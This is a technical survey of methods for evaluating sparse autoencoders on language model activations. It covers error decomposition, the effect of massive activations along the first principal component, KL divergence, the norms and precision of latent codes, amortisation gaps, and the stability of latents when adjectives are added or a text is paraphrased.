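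Tests on networks whose features are partly known avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The rules of the game determine the position after every move, so they had correct labels for features such as "there is a knight on F3". They measured how well the best latent detected each feature and how much of the board they could reconstruct from high-precision latents. Unlike synthetic directions, these representations came from training a real network. But the network may represent the board in different terms from these labels.

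In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a language task that researchers understand well. GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The relevant features are the two names and their order. They used these features as labels to build a supervised dictionary and compared SAEs with it. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task but were less effective for controlling the model's answers. In some cases, a slightly stronger feature hid one that mattered for the answer, and in others the SAEs split a binary feature into many small latents.

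Such comparisons are possible only for features that someone can label. Evaluators have no labels for most of what a language model represents, but they can still measure exactly which part of each activation the SAE fails to reconstruct.

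## Breaking down reconstruction error by token and by direction

For each token, an SAE's error vector is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}.$$

FVU condenses the error vectors of a whole sample into one number. The individual vectors show which tokens an SAE reconstructs badly and which directions it misses. Both follow fairly regular patterns, and a good average can hide large errors in some directions. One set of SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside a single direction.

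### Error on individual tokens

The evaluator first computes the squared length of the error, $\|e(x)\|^2$, for every token in a sample, and looks at the whole distribution. It helps to record both this number and its ratio to the activation's squared distance from the mean. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 500, and another has a squared distance of 100 and a squared error of 50. The first adds ten times as much to the FVU, but its error is only 5% of its squared distance, compared with 50% for the second.

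Reconstruction error also varies with a token's position in the text. The first token often has an activation vector with a much larger norm than the rest, and SAEs tend to reconstruct early tokens more easily. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) therefore excludes the first 200 positions of every text.

The evaluator can then group errors by token and context. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) tested public SAEs for GPT-2 small on single tokens with no text before them. Tokens that were more common in web text had lower error, though the pattern was weaker for pairs of tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this pattern to the training data, where some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so an SAE lowers its average error most by learning the common ones. When they gave each token its own learned vector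 to add to the reconstruction, their SAEs reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active latents.

An evaluator should read the tokens with the largest errors in context, not just list them. Engels and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, the token alone predicted the size of the error well only in the first few layers. In later layers, the full activation, which also reflects the preceding text, predicted it much better.

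### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's error is predictable. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. After excluding the early positions, they had about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

The first regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation, $\|e(x)\|^2 \approx a \cdot x$, with one fixed vector $a$ for each SAE. It explained between 70% and 95% of the variance. Missing features could produce this linear relationship, even though squared length is not a linear function. Suppose an SAE has no latents for two features with perpendicular unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, whose strengths are always 3 and 2 when present. The squared error is 9 when only the first is present, 4 when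 only the second is, and 13 when both are. The vector $a = 3f_1 + 2f_2$ gives the same values. The match is only approximate if features overlap or vary in strength.

The second regression predicts the error vector itself, $e(x) \approx Bx$, with one fixed matrix $B$. The variance explained ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, so $B$ was not only correcting for shrinkage, which made the reconstructions about 10% shorter than the activations. If it were, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the similarity would be close to 1.

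The third regression predicts a wider SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a narrower SAE's squared error on that token by a constant. The predictions were good, though less so when the SAEs were further apart in width. Wider SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as narrower ones, so an evaluator can find many of the difficult tokens before training a wider SAE.

### Linear and nonlinear error

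The second regression splits each error vector into two parts:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}} .$$

The split matters because the linear and nonlinear parts of the error respond differently to a wider dictionary. For the middle layers of both Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part was a roughly constant share of the activations' variance at a given L0, whatever the width. They saw the same pattern on individual tokens. In a hypothetical example, an SAE has an FVU of 0.25, split equally between linear and nonlinear error. A wider SAE with the same L0 and an FVU of 0.20 would still have a nonlinear error of 0.125, while the linear error would fall from 0.125 to 0.075. In other layers, the nonlinear part decreased somewhat with width. Raising L0 also reduced it.

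Engels and colleagues propose that an SAE's error has three sources: features that have no latent yet, possible dense structure (parts of the activation that no short list of directions can describe), and mistakes the SAE introduces by giving latents the wrong directions or strengths. They suggest that linear error comes mostly from the first two sources and nonlinear error mostly from the third. If they are right, a large linear error is a reason to try a wider dictionary, but a large nonlinear error will probably remain even then.

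Several tests support a real difference between linear and nonlinear error. Across 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was less predictable than that of the linear error, as expected if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing features. The researchers also trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The one trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretation. These differences are small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so nonlinear error is not harmless noise.

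The three-source explanation is less certain. To test it, Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, since they knew which directions these contained. They added noise to imitate dense structure or the SAE's own mistakes, and their estimates of the two sources had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. When they built activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The method therefore depends on real activations having a structure similar to SAE reconstructions, which nobody has established.

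Attempts to remove the nonlinear error had limited success. The encoder might cause this error by choosing poor latents from a good dictionary. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for better latents on each activation, using the same dictionary and number of latents. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Evaluators can measure this error but cannot yet say which features, if any, it contains.

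### Separating the largest direction

An evaluator can also choose a direction in advance and measure the error along it and outside it. The obvious choice is the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector. Models use these massive activations to create attention sinks, tokens that draw attention from later positions largely regardless of content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that PC1 carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

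Let $v_1$ be a vector of length 1 along PC1, and let $e_\perp$ be the part of the error perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|e\|^2 = (v_1 \cdot e)^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2 .$$

The variance of the activations divides in the same way into $V_1$ along PC1 and $V_\perp$ outside it. Averaging the errors and dividing by the total variance gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{V_1}{V_1+V_\perp}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}(v_1 \cdot e)^2}{V_1} + \frac{V_\perp}{V_1+V_\perp}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{V_\perp}.$$

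With $w_1 = V_1/(V_1+V_\perp)$ for PC1's share of the variance, this becomes

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where "content" is Delisle and Tan's name for everything outside PC1. Their SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. Total FVU was therefore about $(1-w_1)$ times content FVU.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, $w_1$ was 0.99888 and content FVU was 0.330. Total FVU was therefore $0.00112 \times 0.330 \approx 0.00037$, or 99.96% of variance explained. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain 99.89%, so differences in how well SAEs reconstruct the rest of the activation can change variance explained by at most 0.11 percentage points.

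| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |

Of these four, the Qwen SAEs have the lowest total error and the highest content error, but they still capture some structure outside PC1. A Qwen SAE left 32% of the content variance unexplained, compared with 47% for the 64 best principal components for each token on the same data.

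PC1's share also depends on which tokens the evaluator includes. A published SAE for Pythia-160M had a total FVU of 0.024 on texts of 128 tokens and 0.119 on texts of 2,049 tokens, while its content FVU hardly changed, at 0.194 and 0.178. Short texts contain a larger share of first tokens, which have massive activations. Excluding the first token reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so excluding early positions does not always remove PC1's dominance.

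Many published SAEs have little or no problem of this kind. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections and for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, though the ratio reached 1.56 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The median was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, whose developers had removed extreme activations from the training data, the median was 98.8 on all tokens, but the ratio was usually about 1.03 once Delisle and Tan removed extreme activations from the test data too. An evaluator can check any SAE by computing $w_1$ on the test sample and reporting content FVU next to total FVU.

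### How latents share the largest direction

PC1 affects the latents as well as the average. An SAE could represent it with a single latent pointing along $v_1$, but it could also combine several latents that point only partly that way. Take a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v_1$ and two latents with the directions

$$d_+ = 0.5\,v_1 + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v_1 - 0.87\,u .$$

If both activate with strength $s$, their sum is $s\,v_1$, because their components along $u$ cancel. A second SAE could use another perpendicular direction, $u'$, in place of $u$. It would reconstruct PC1 just as well, but its latents would have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with those of the first. The TopK training objective doesn't favor either pair, nor does it favor replacing a pair with a single latent as long as the SAE has active latents to spare.

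Now suppose an evaluator measures a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the language model's loss increases. Removing $d_+$ leaves $0.5s\,v_1 - 0.87s\,u$, which halves the PC1 component and adds a large component along $u$. In a massive activation, $s$ is very large, so even a latent with no meaning of its own can appear very important.

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 64, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They counted a latent as recurring if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In five models where PC1 dominated, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most important latents failed to recur. Of 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have failed to recur. Each model had between 38 and 106 latents that pointed partly along PC1, or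 about 1% of the dictionary. At most 2.6% of these latents recurred.

To check the cause, the researchers removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1. In four of the five models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent, so the ranking largely measured broken cancellations.

An L1 penalty should discourage this arrangement, because the two latents above need a total activation of $2s$ where a single aligned latent needs only $s$. In GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK training raised the share of recurring latents among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or content FVU. However, it did not replace the partly aligned latents with a single PC1 latent. Their number grew from 65 to about 1,300, though most now recurred. The penalty seems to make different runs learn similar combinations, which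 does not follow from the simple example.

### Removing the largest direction

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call a bypass, is to handle PC1 separately. They subtract $(v_1 \cdot x)\,v_1$ from each centred activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the PC1 component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

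Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions at least slightly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens they used 27, compared with three in GPT-2, so the bypass freed many more latents in Qwen. The bypass adds one number per token, but when the researchers reduced the sparse budget to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of the improvement.

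For an existing SAE, the evaluator can exclude from the importance ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removed less than 4% of latents, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. The new ranking was also more useful for editing. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by changing five latents. They never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with latents from the original ranking, but succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively, with latents from the new one.

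The correction makes little difference where PC1 is less dominant. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents recurred without the correction, a higher share than in the dictionary as a whole. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 carries only 11% of the variance, 96% recurred. SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty were also unaffected in every model tested. The bypass lowered interpretation scores for the top latents in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so it is not a general improvement.

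The size of the problem also depends on how the evaluator measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activation with other positive values of the same latent instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred even without the bypass, compared with only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's. Removing PC1 changes which latents rank highest, but not how many recur overall. The share of latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68% across the dictionaries, with or without the bypass.

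### How much the error harms the model

The size of an error doesn't determine how much it harms the model's predictions, so the evaluator also has to insert the reconstruction into the model. Loss recovered can make a harmful error look small because its zero baseline is lenient. Delisle and Tan found that inserting an SAE raised the loss of Pythia-6.9B from 2.967 to 3.205. On the same text, the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, about a fifth of the size, had a loss of 3.190. The SAE therefore raised the loss by slightly more than the difference between the two unmodified models.

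But if zeroing the activation made the model assign equal probability to each of its roughly 50,000 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8, and loss recovered would be about 97%.

Massive activations probably make the baseline even easier to beat. Replacing only the PC1 component with its average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44, so much of the damage from zeroing an activation may come from losing a direction that almost any SAE reconstructs. Delta LM loss avoids this problem, and is easier to interpret when compared with the loss of a smaller model on the same text.

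The loss also misses some changes, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose a model gives that token a probability of 0.4 and another word 0.5. If the SAE shifts the 0.5 to a third word, the loss stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the whole prediction into account:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

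where $P$ is the model's original prediction, $Q$ is its prediction with the SAE inserted, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee used this measure to compare SAE errors in GPT-2 small with random errors of the same length. In the residual stream, the SAE errors changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random ones. He called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to fall systematically on directions that the model relies on. Another possible explanation was that random errors have unusually little effect, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a direction chosen uniformly at random lies mostly along those where they hardly vary.

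Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used a more realistic comparison. They moved a real activation either towards another real activation or towards an artificial one generated to match the mean and covariance of real activations. Moving towards the real one changed the output more, which suggested that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of real features. But both moves follow the direction $x_{\text{target}} - x$, so they also subtract part of the original activation, which has a strong effect of its own.

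*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) removed this flaw by using the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$. Real and artificial activations then gave nearly the same result, and Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its finding. Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's test on about two million tokens. SAE errors again did much more damage than evenly random ones, but the damage was generally close to that of the new baselines. At layer 6, the difference nearly disappeared.

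This largely settles the original dispute for GPT-2 small by showing that most of the excess damage came from the choice of baseline. SAE errors are still harmful, about as damaging as a move of the same length along the difference between two unrelated activations. The length of an error also remains a poor guide to its effect. For example, end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, have large reconstruction errors but low KL divergence.

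Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why the comparison varied considerably between layers. Massive activations might be part of the reason. If the covariance used for the artificial activations included first tokens, most of it would lie along PC1, and so would the artificial directions. Differences between real activations would lie mostly along PC1 only when one of the pair was a massive activation. The two baselines gave similar results, which counts against this explanation, but a test without the massive activations would be more conclusive.

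## Checking which latents are active on a single input, and how strongly

An accurate reconstruction can come from the wrong latents, so an evaluator also has to check the SAE's code, the list of latent activations $z(x)$ for an input. The code's total strength is easy to check, but it can be right even when the latents are wrong. Checking whether the right latents are active requires known features. In one set of synthetic tests, most SAEs activated largely the wrong latents. Without known features, as in language models, an evaluator can still test whether the relevant latents stay active after a small change to the input. In one test, adding adjectives before a noun switched off 20 to 60% of the noun's latents.

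### Total strength

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, compare the norm of a code with the norm of the activation. A norm is a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let $x$ be the activation after subtracting the decoder bias, and suppose that all decoder directions have length 1 and that the SAE reconstructs $x$ exactly. Then

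$$\|x\|^2 = \Big\|\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i z_i^2}_{\|z\|^2} + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i z_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j) .$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the last sum is zero and the two norms are equal. For example, if two latents have perpendicular directions and activations of 3 and 4, the code and the activation both have length 5. If their directions instead have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the activation's squared length is $25 + 2 \times 12 \times 0.1 = 27.4$, so its length is 5.23.

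Lee and colleagues call this estimate of the code's norm "approximate feature activation". To check a published SAE, they plot the norm of the activation against the norm of the code for 1,000 texts. They call this a ZF plot, after their symbols for the two vectors. Points on the diagonal have equal norms. Off the diagonal, the code is too strong or too weak for the activation, depending on the side.

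When the reconstruction is exact, the distance from the diagonal depends only on how the active directions overlap. If the code is longer than the activation, the latents partly cancel. For example, when the two latents that share the largest principal component are both active at $s$, they add up to an activation vector of length $s$, while the code has length $1.41s$. If the code is shorter, the latents point partly the same way. When the reconstruction is not exact, a short code can also be a sign of shrinkage.

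A code can have the correct norm even when the wrong latents are active. On an input with both features, Dictionary A from the ten-input example activates two latents at 1, and Dictionary B activates its combined latent at $\sqrt{2}$. Both codes have a norm of $\sqrt{2}$, the same as the activation, but Dictionary B's latent for feature a is inactive.

### How much the bound guarantees

Lee and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the norms can differ. If no two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity above $\varepsilon$, then

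$$\big|\,\|x\|^2 - \|z\|^2\,\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\big(\|z\|_1^2 - \|z\|^2\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon(m-1)\,\|z\|^2 ,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the latent activations and $m$ is the number of latents. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1+\varepsilon(m-1)} \;\le\; \|z\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|x\|^2}{1-\varepsilon(m-1)} .$$

The upper limit exists only if $\varepsilon(m-1)$ is below 1. For the 12,288 latents of a typical GPT-2 SAE, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00008. No dictionary can meet this condition, because among 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more (the Welch bound). The lower limit still holds but is very loose. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it only requires the code to be at least 1/35 as long as the activation.

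The middle expression in the first inequality gives a tighter limit. If only $k$ latents are active, $\|z\|_1^2$ is at most $k\|z\|^2$, so $k$ can replace $m$. With 32 active latents, $\varepsilon$ then has to be below 0.032, and only overlaps between active latents count. This still assumes the worst case, where all overlaps change the norm in the same direction. For 32 equally strong latents with random directions in 768 dimensions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the squared norms typically differ by about 5%. The approximation can therefore be good even when the bound doesn't guarantee it. But trained directions are not random, so an evaluator should calculate the sum over overlaps directly, which requires only the code and the dictionary.

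The same problem affects the score that Lee and colleagues propose for each input:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LBO}}(x) = \frac{\big|\,\|x\|^2 - \|z\|^2\,\big|}{(m-1)\,\|z\|^2} .$$

This is the smallest maximum overlap a dictionary would need to produce the activation from that code. With 12,288 latents, a code half as long as the activation scores 0.00024, and one twice as long scores 0.00006. Every real dictionary of this size has far more overlap than that, so neither score rules anything out. The score also can never exceed 0.00008 for a code that is too long, but has no upper limit for one that is too short. The plain ratio $\|z\|/\|x\|$ is easier to interpret and does not shrink automatically as the dictionary gets wider.

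Lee and colleagues found that the score and the reconstruction error followed similar trends across layers, but their distributions over inputs had different shapes. They also calculated that a dictionary of this size could keep all overlaps below about 0.5. Published SAEs often exceed such limits, which they take as a sign that the dictionaries are unreliable. But the theorem behind this limit shows only that a dictionary with less overlap exists, not that the model arranges its features that way, and a single pair of similar directions is enough to exceed the limit.

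### An SAE that matches the norms

Lee and colleagues designed an SAE, top-AFA, that chooses how many latents to activate. It adds them from strongest to weakest until the norm of the code is as close as possible to that of the activation. The training loss includes an extra term, $\lambda(\|z\| - \|x\|)^2$. They compared top-AFA with TopK and BatchTopK on three layers of GPT-2 small. The table gives the normalised reconstruction error, with the average number of active latents in brackets.

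| SAE | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, $k=64$ | 0.0495 (64) | 0.0572 (64) | 0.0636 (64) |
| BatchTopK, $k=1024$ | 0.000165 (1,024) | 0.000193 (1,024) | 0.000187 (1,024) |
| Top-AFA, $\lambda=1/32$ | 0.000164 (2,037) | 0.000233 (2,067) | 0.000208 (2,104) |
| Top-AFA, $\lambda=1/128$ | 0.132 (315) | 0.0048 (1,534) | 0.0033 (1,579) |

Top-AFA reaches almost the same error as BatchTopK but needs twice as many latents. Neither result is impressive at this density. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so any vector a dictionary can produce there needs at most 768 of its latents, and a code with 2,000 active latents is not usefully sparse.

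The design is meant to remove the need to choose $k$, but the results depend heavily on $\lambda$. At layer 6, lowering $\lambda$ from 1/32 to 1/128 raised the error to 0.132, about twice that of BatchTopK with only 32 active latents. Lee and colleagues say they cannot explain why 1/32 works best. Matching the norms does not seem to be enough to find the right number of latents.

### Precision and recall of the active set

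When the true features are known, an evaluator can check the active set directly. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, match each latent to a true feature by comparing decoder directions. For one input, let $S$ be the set of features that are present and $\hat{S}$ the set of features whose latents are active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap \hat{S}|}{|\hat{S}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap \hat{S}|}{|S|} .$$

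Precision and recall are the same ratios here as for a single latent, but calculated over all latents on one input instead of over all inputs for one latent. On input 7 of the ten-input example, Dictionary B activates only the combined latent. If we match that latent to feature b, the active set has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from 100 or 5,000 features, with ten present on each input, and trained SAEs with as many latents as features. The last row of the table shows the results expected from activating latents at random.

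| SAE | Active latents, 100 features | Precision | Active latents, 5,000 features | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 90 | about 0.1 | about 120 | 0.009 |
| JumpReLU | about 90 | about 0.1 | about 300 | 0.005 |
| TopK | 10 | 0.49 | about 10 | 0.03 |
| Random choice | any | 0.1 | any | 0.002 |

With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had high recall only because they activated nearly every latent, and their precision was no better than chance. With 5,000 features, a precision of 0.009 among 120 active latents means that the SAE found about one of the ten true features. An evaluator should always compare precision and recall with the scores of a random set of latents of the same size.

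The TopK result for 5,000 features is uncertain because the paper's text and figure captions conflict. According to the text, almost all the latents are wrong, and TopK's dictionary is good only at small sizes. The captions report a precision of about 0.5 and accurate directions at every size.

### Encoder error and dictionary error

A wrong active set can have two causes. Either the dictionary lacks the right directions, or the encoder chooses badly from a good dictionary. To tell them apart, an evaluator can ignore the encoder and search for the best sparse code on each input separately:

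$$z^*(x) = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

Barin-Pacela and colleagues solve this with FISTA, an algorithm that starts with all latents at zero, adjusts them all to reduce the reconstruction error, moves every value towards zero by a small amount, and repeats these steps until the code stops changing. Because it adjusts all latents together, FISTA can correct for overlapping directions, unlike matching pursuit, which selects one latent at a time. Suppose $x = 2d_1 + d_2$ and the two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Matching pursuit gives the first latent an activation of 2.5, which includes part of the contribution from $d_2$, and then gives the second only 0.75. With a very small $\lambda$, FISTA finds values close to 2 and 1.

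An SAE's encoder is a fast approximation to this search, and the difference between its code and the best one is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to give the best code for every activation. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a standard encoder, with one linear layer and one nonlinear step, cannot give the best code for every sparse combination of features, even when the activation contains enough information to recover them.

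To see why, suppose that three features in two dimensions have unit directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, each 120 degrees apart, and that at most two features are present at once, with positive strengths. Each activation then has only one correct code. The first latent's encoder row must be perpendicular to $d_2$ to give the right strength when features 1 and 2 are present, and perpendicular to $d_3$ to do so when features 1 and 3 are present. In two dimensions, only a row of zeros is perpendicular to both. If each row instead equals the latent's own direction, the activation $d_1 + 2d_2$ gives the first latent an input of $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$, so the latent is inactive although its feature is present. A search for the code of that activation would find both features.

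The proof covers all possible combinations of features, but a language model may use only some of them, so O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap. They used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features present at a time, and gave every method the true dictionary so only the encoder could cause errors. An encoder with an extra hidden layer recovered the codes nearly 10% better than the standard encoder, and searching for the codes separately on each input did best.

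With a trained SAE, the evaluator compares three codes for the same inputs.

| Dictionary | How the code is found | Result if only the encoder is poor | Result if the dictionary is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE's own | SAE encoder | poor | poor |
| SAE's own | separate search | good | poor |
| True features | separate search | good | good |

If the search fails even with the true dictionary, sparsity alone is not enough to recover the features, or $\lambda$ is badly chosen.

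Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each code by the average correlation between a feature's true strength and the activation of its matched latent. Searching for codes with the true dictionary scored at least 0.95 for up to 10,000 features, so the problem was solvable. The SAE encoders mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4, and searching with the SAEs' own dictionaries gave about the same scores. A classical method that alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95 on the smaller problems. The researchers conclude that the dictionary, not the encoder, limits SAEs.

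Their own results include an exception, in which the encoder was weaker than the dictionary. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and a search using it scored 0.87, yet about half of the latents that the encoder activated were wrong. The encoder also contributed to some of the other failures. With 5,000 features and a better choice of $\lambda$, the search raised the score of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4.

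The larger dictionaries may have failed partly because they had too little training data. The comparison across sizes used 5,000 training activations, so in a dictionary of 5,000 features, each feature appeared in only about ten of them. The classical method also failed at 5,000 features, with an average cosine of about 0.25. With 100 features, the SAEs did not come close to the classical method even with 100,000 training activations, but the researchers did not report the same test for thousands of features.

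An encoder can also do well on familiar combinations of features and fail on new ones. In a small example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained on two of the three possible pairs. A larger encoder recovered these pairs almost perfectly, but on the missing pair it activated only combinations seen in training. An evaluator who knows the true features should therefore calculate precision and recall separately for rare combinations.

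For a language model, the true dictionary is unknown, and there are no labels for computing precision and recall. The evaluator can still replace the encoder with a search and measure how much the reconstruction error falls at the same number of active latents. A large drop shows that the encoder is poor. A small drop, like the one Engels and colleagues found, suggests that a better encoder would not improve reconstruction much, but it does not show whether the dictionary is right.

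### Stability when the input changes slightly

Without known features, an evaluator can change an input in a way that should leave some features in place. If "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel", the latents for the shovel should stay active and some latents for the colour should join them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns. They put each noun into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as colours, sizes and conditions. At the noun's tokens, they recorded the set $S_0$ of latents active without adjectives and the set $S_j$ active with $j$ adjectives. The share of lost latents is

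$$R_j = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_j|}{|S_0|} .$$

If a noun has 40 active latents on its own and 26 of them remain active when an adjective precedes it, $R_1$ is 0.35, no matter how many new latents appear.

The researchers tested public SAEs for eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 27B, and typically found losses between 20 and 60%. The first adjective caused the largest loss, which rose with depth to about 50% in the later layers. Using five adjectives added roughly another 20 percentage points. They had found much better results on synthetic data, where they compared the latents for a pair of features with the latents for each feature alone. The two sets largely agreed in SAEs that were wide enough, so an SAE can preserve its latents under ideal conditions.

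Bolik and colleagues looked for the lost latents in earlier layers by applying the same SAE there. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of them had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun. The model may therefore have used the information before that layer, although an SAE is unreliable on layers it was not trained on. Of these previously active latents, about 80% received an input close to zero at the noun, and few received a strongly negative one. The model mostly seemed to have stopped representing these directions rather than pushed against them. But "close to zero" included everything up to the activation threshold, so a latent that narrowly missed it counted the same as one with no input. In Mistral 7B, almost all the inputs were negative.

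Interference from new features is another possible cause. To simulate this, the researchers added up to 2,000 random decoder directions to the noun's activation, scaled so that their sum had the same length as the activation. This caused similar losses in some layers. In the Gemma models, however, these losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. Feature absorption does not seem to explain the result either, since losses were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption.

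Some of the losses may not be errors. Adding an adjective changes the noun's position and the word before it, so a latent for "noun directly after an article" should switch off. This would fit the especially large effect of the first adjective. An evaluator can test for this by inserting a word that adds no property, as in "This is a certain shovel", and subtracting the resulting loss from the loss measured with an adjective.

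Overlapping directions can also make codes unstable. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* relates stability to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between active directions. For two latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, that eigenvalue is 0.1. If both latents stay active, a change of length $\delta$ in the activation can change the best-fitting code by up to $\delta/\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.2\,\delta$, compared with at most $\delta$ for perpendicular directions.

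### Losses that a fixed number of latents causes

If a TopK SAE has exactly $k$ active latents both before and after the input changes, every new latent replaces an old one. With $k = 32$, an adjective that activates eight new latents must switch off eight others, a loss of 25%, even if the noun's features are unchanged. Bolik and colleagues note that such SAEs cannot pass their test. But they found similar losses in JumpReLU SAEs, which can activate more latents when an input has more features, so the fixed $k$ is not the only cause.

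Latents that barely make it into the top $k$ are the most likely to switch off when a text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and averaging the activations over each text. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% switched off after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. In one case, a latent fell from 128th, the last active rank, to 155th, although the paraphrase kept the sentence's content.

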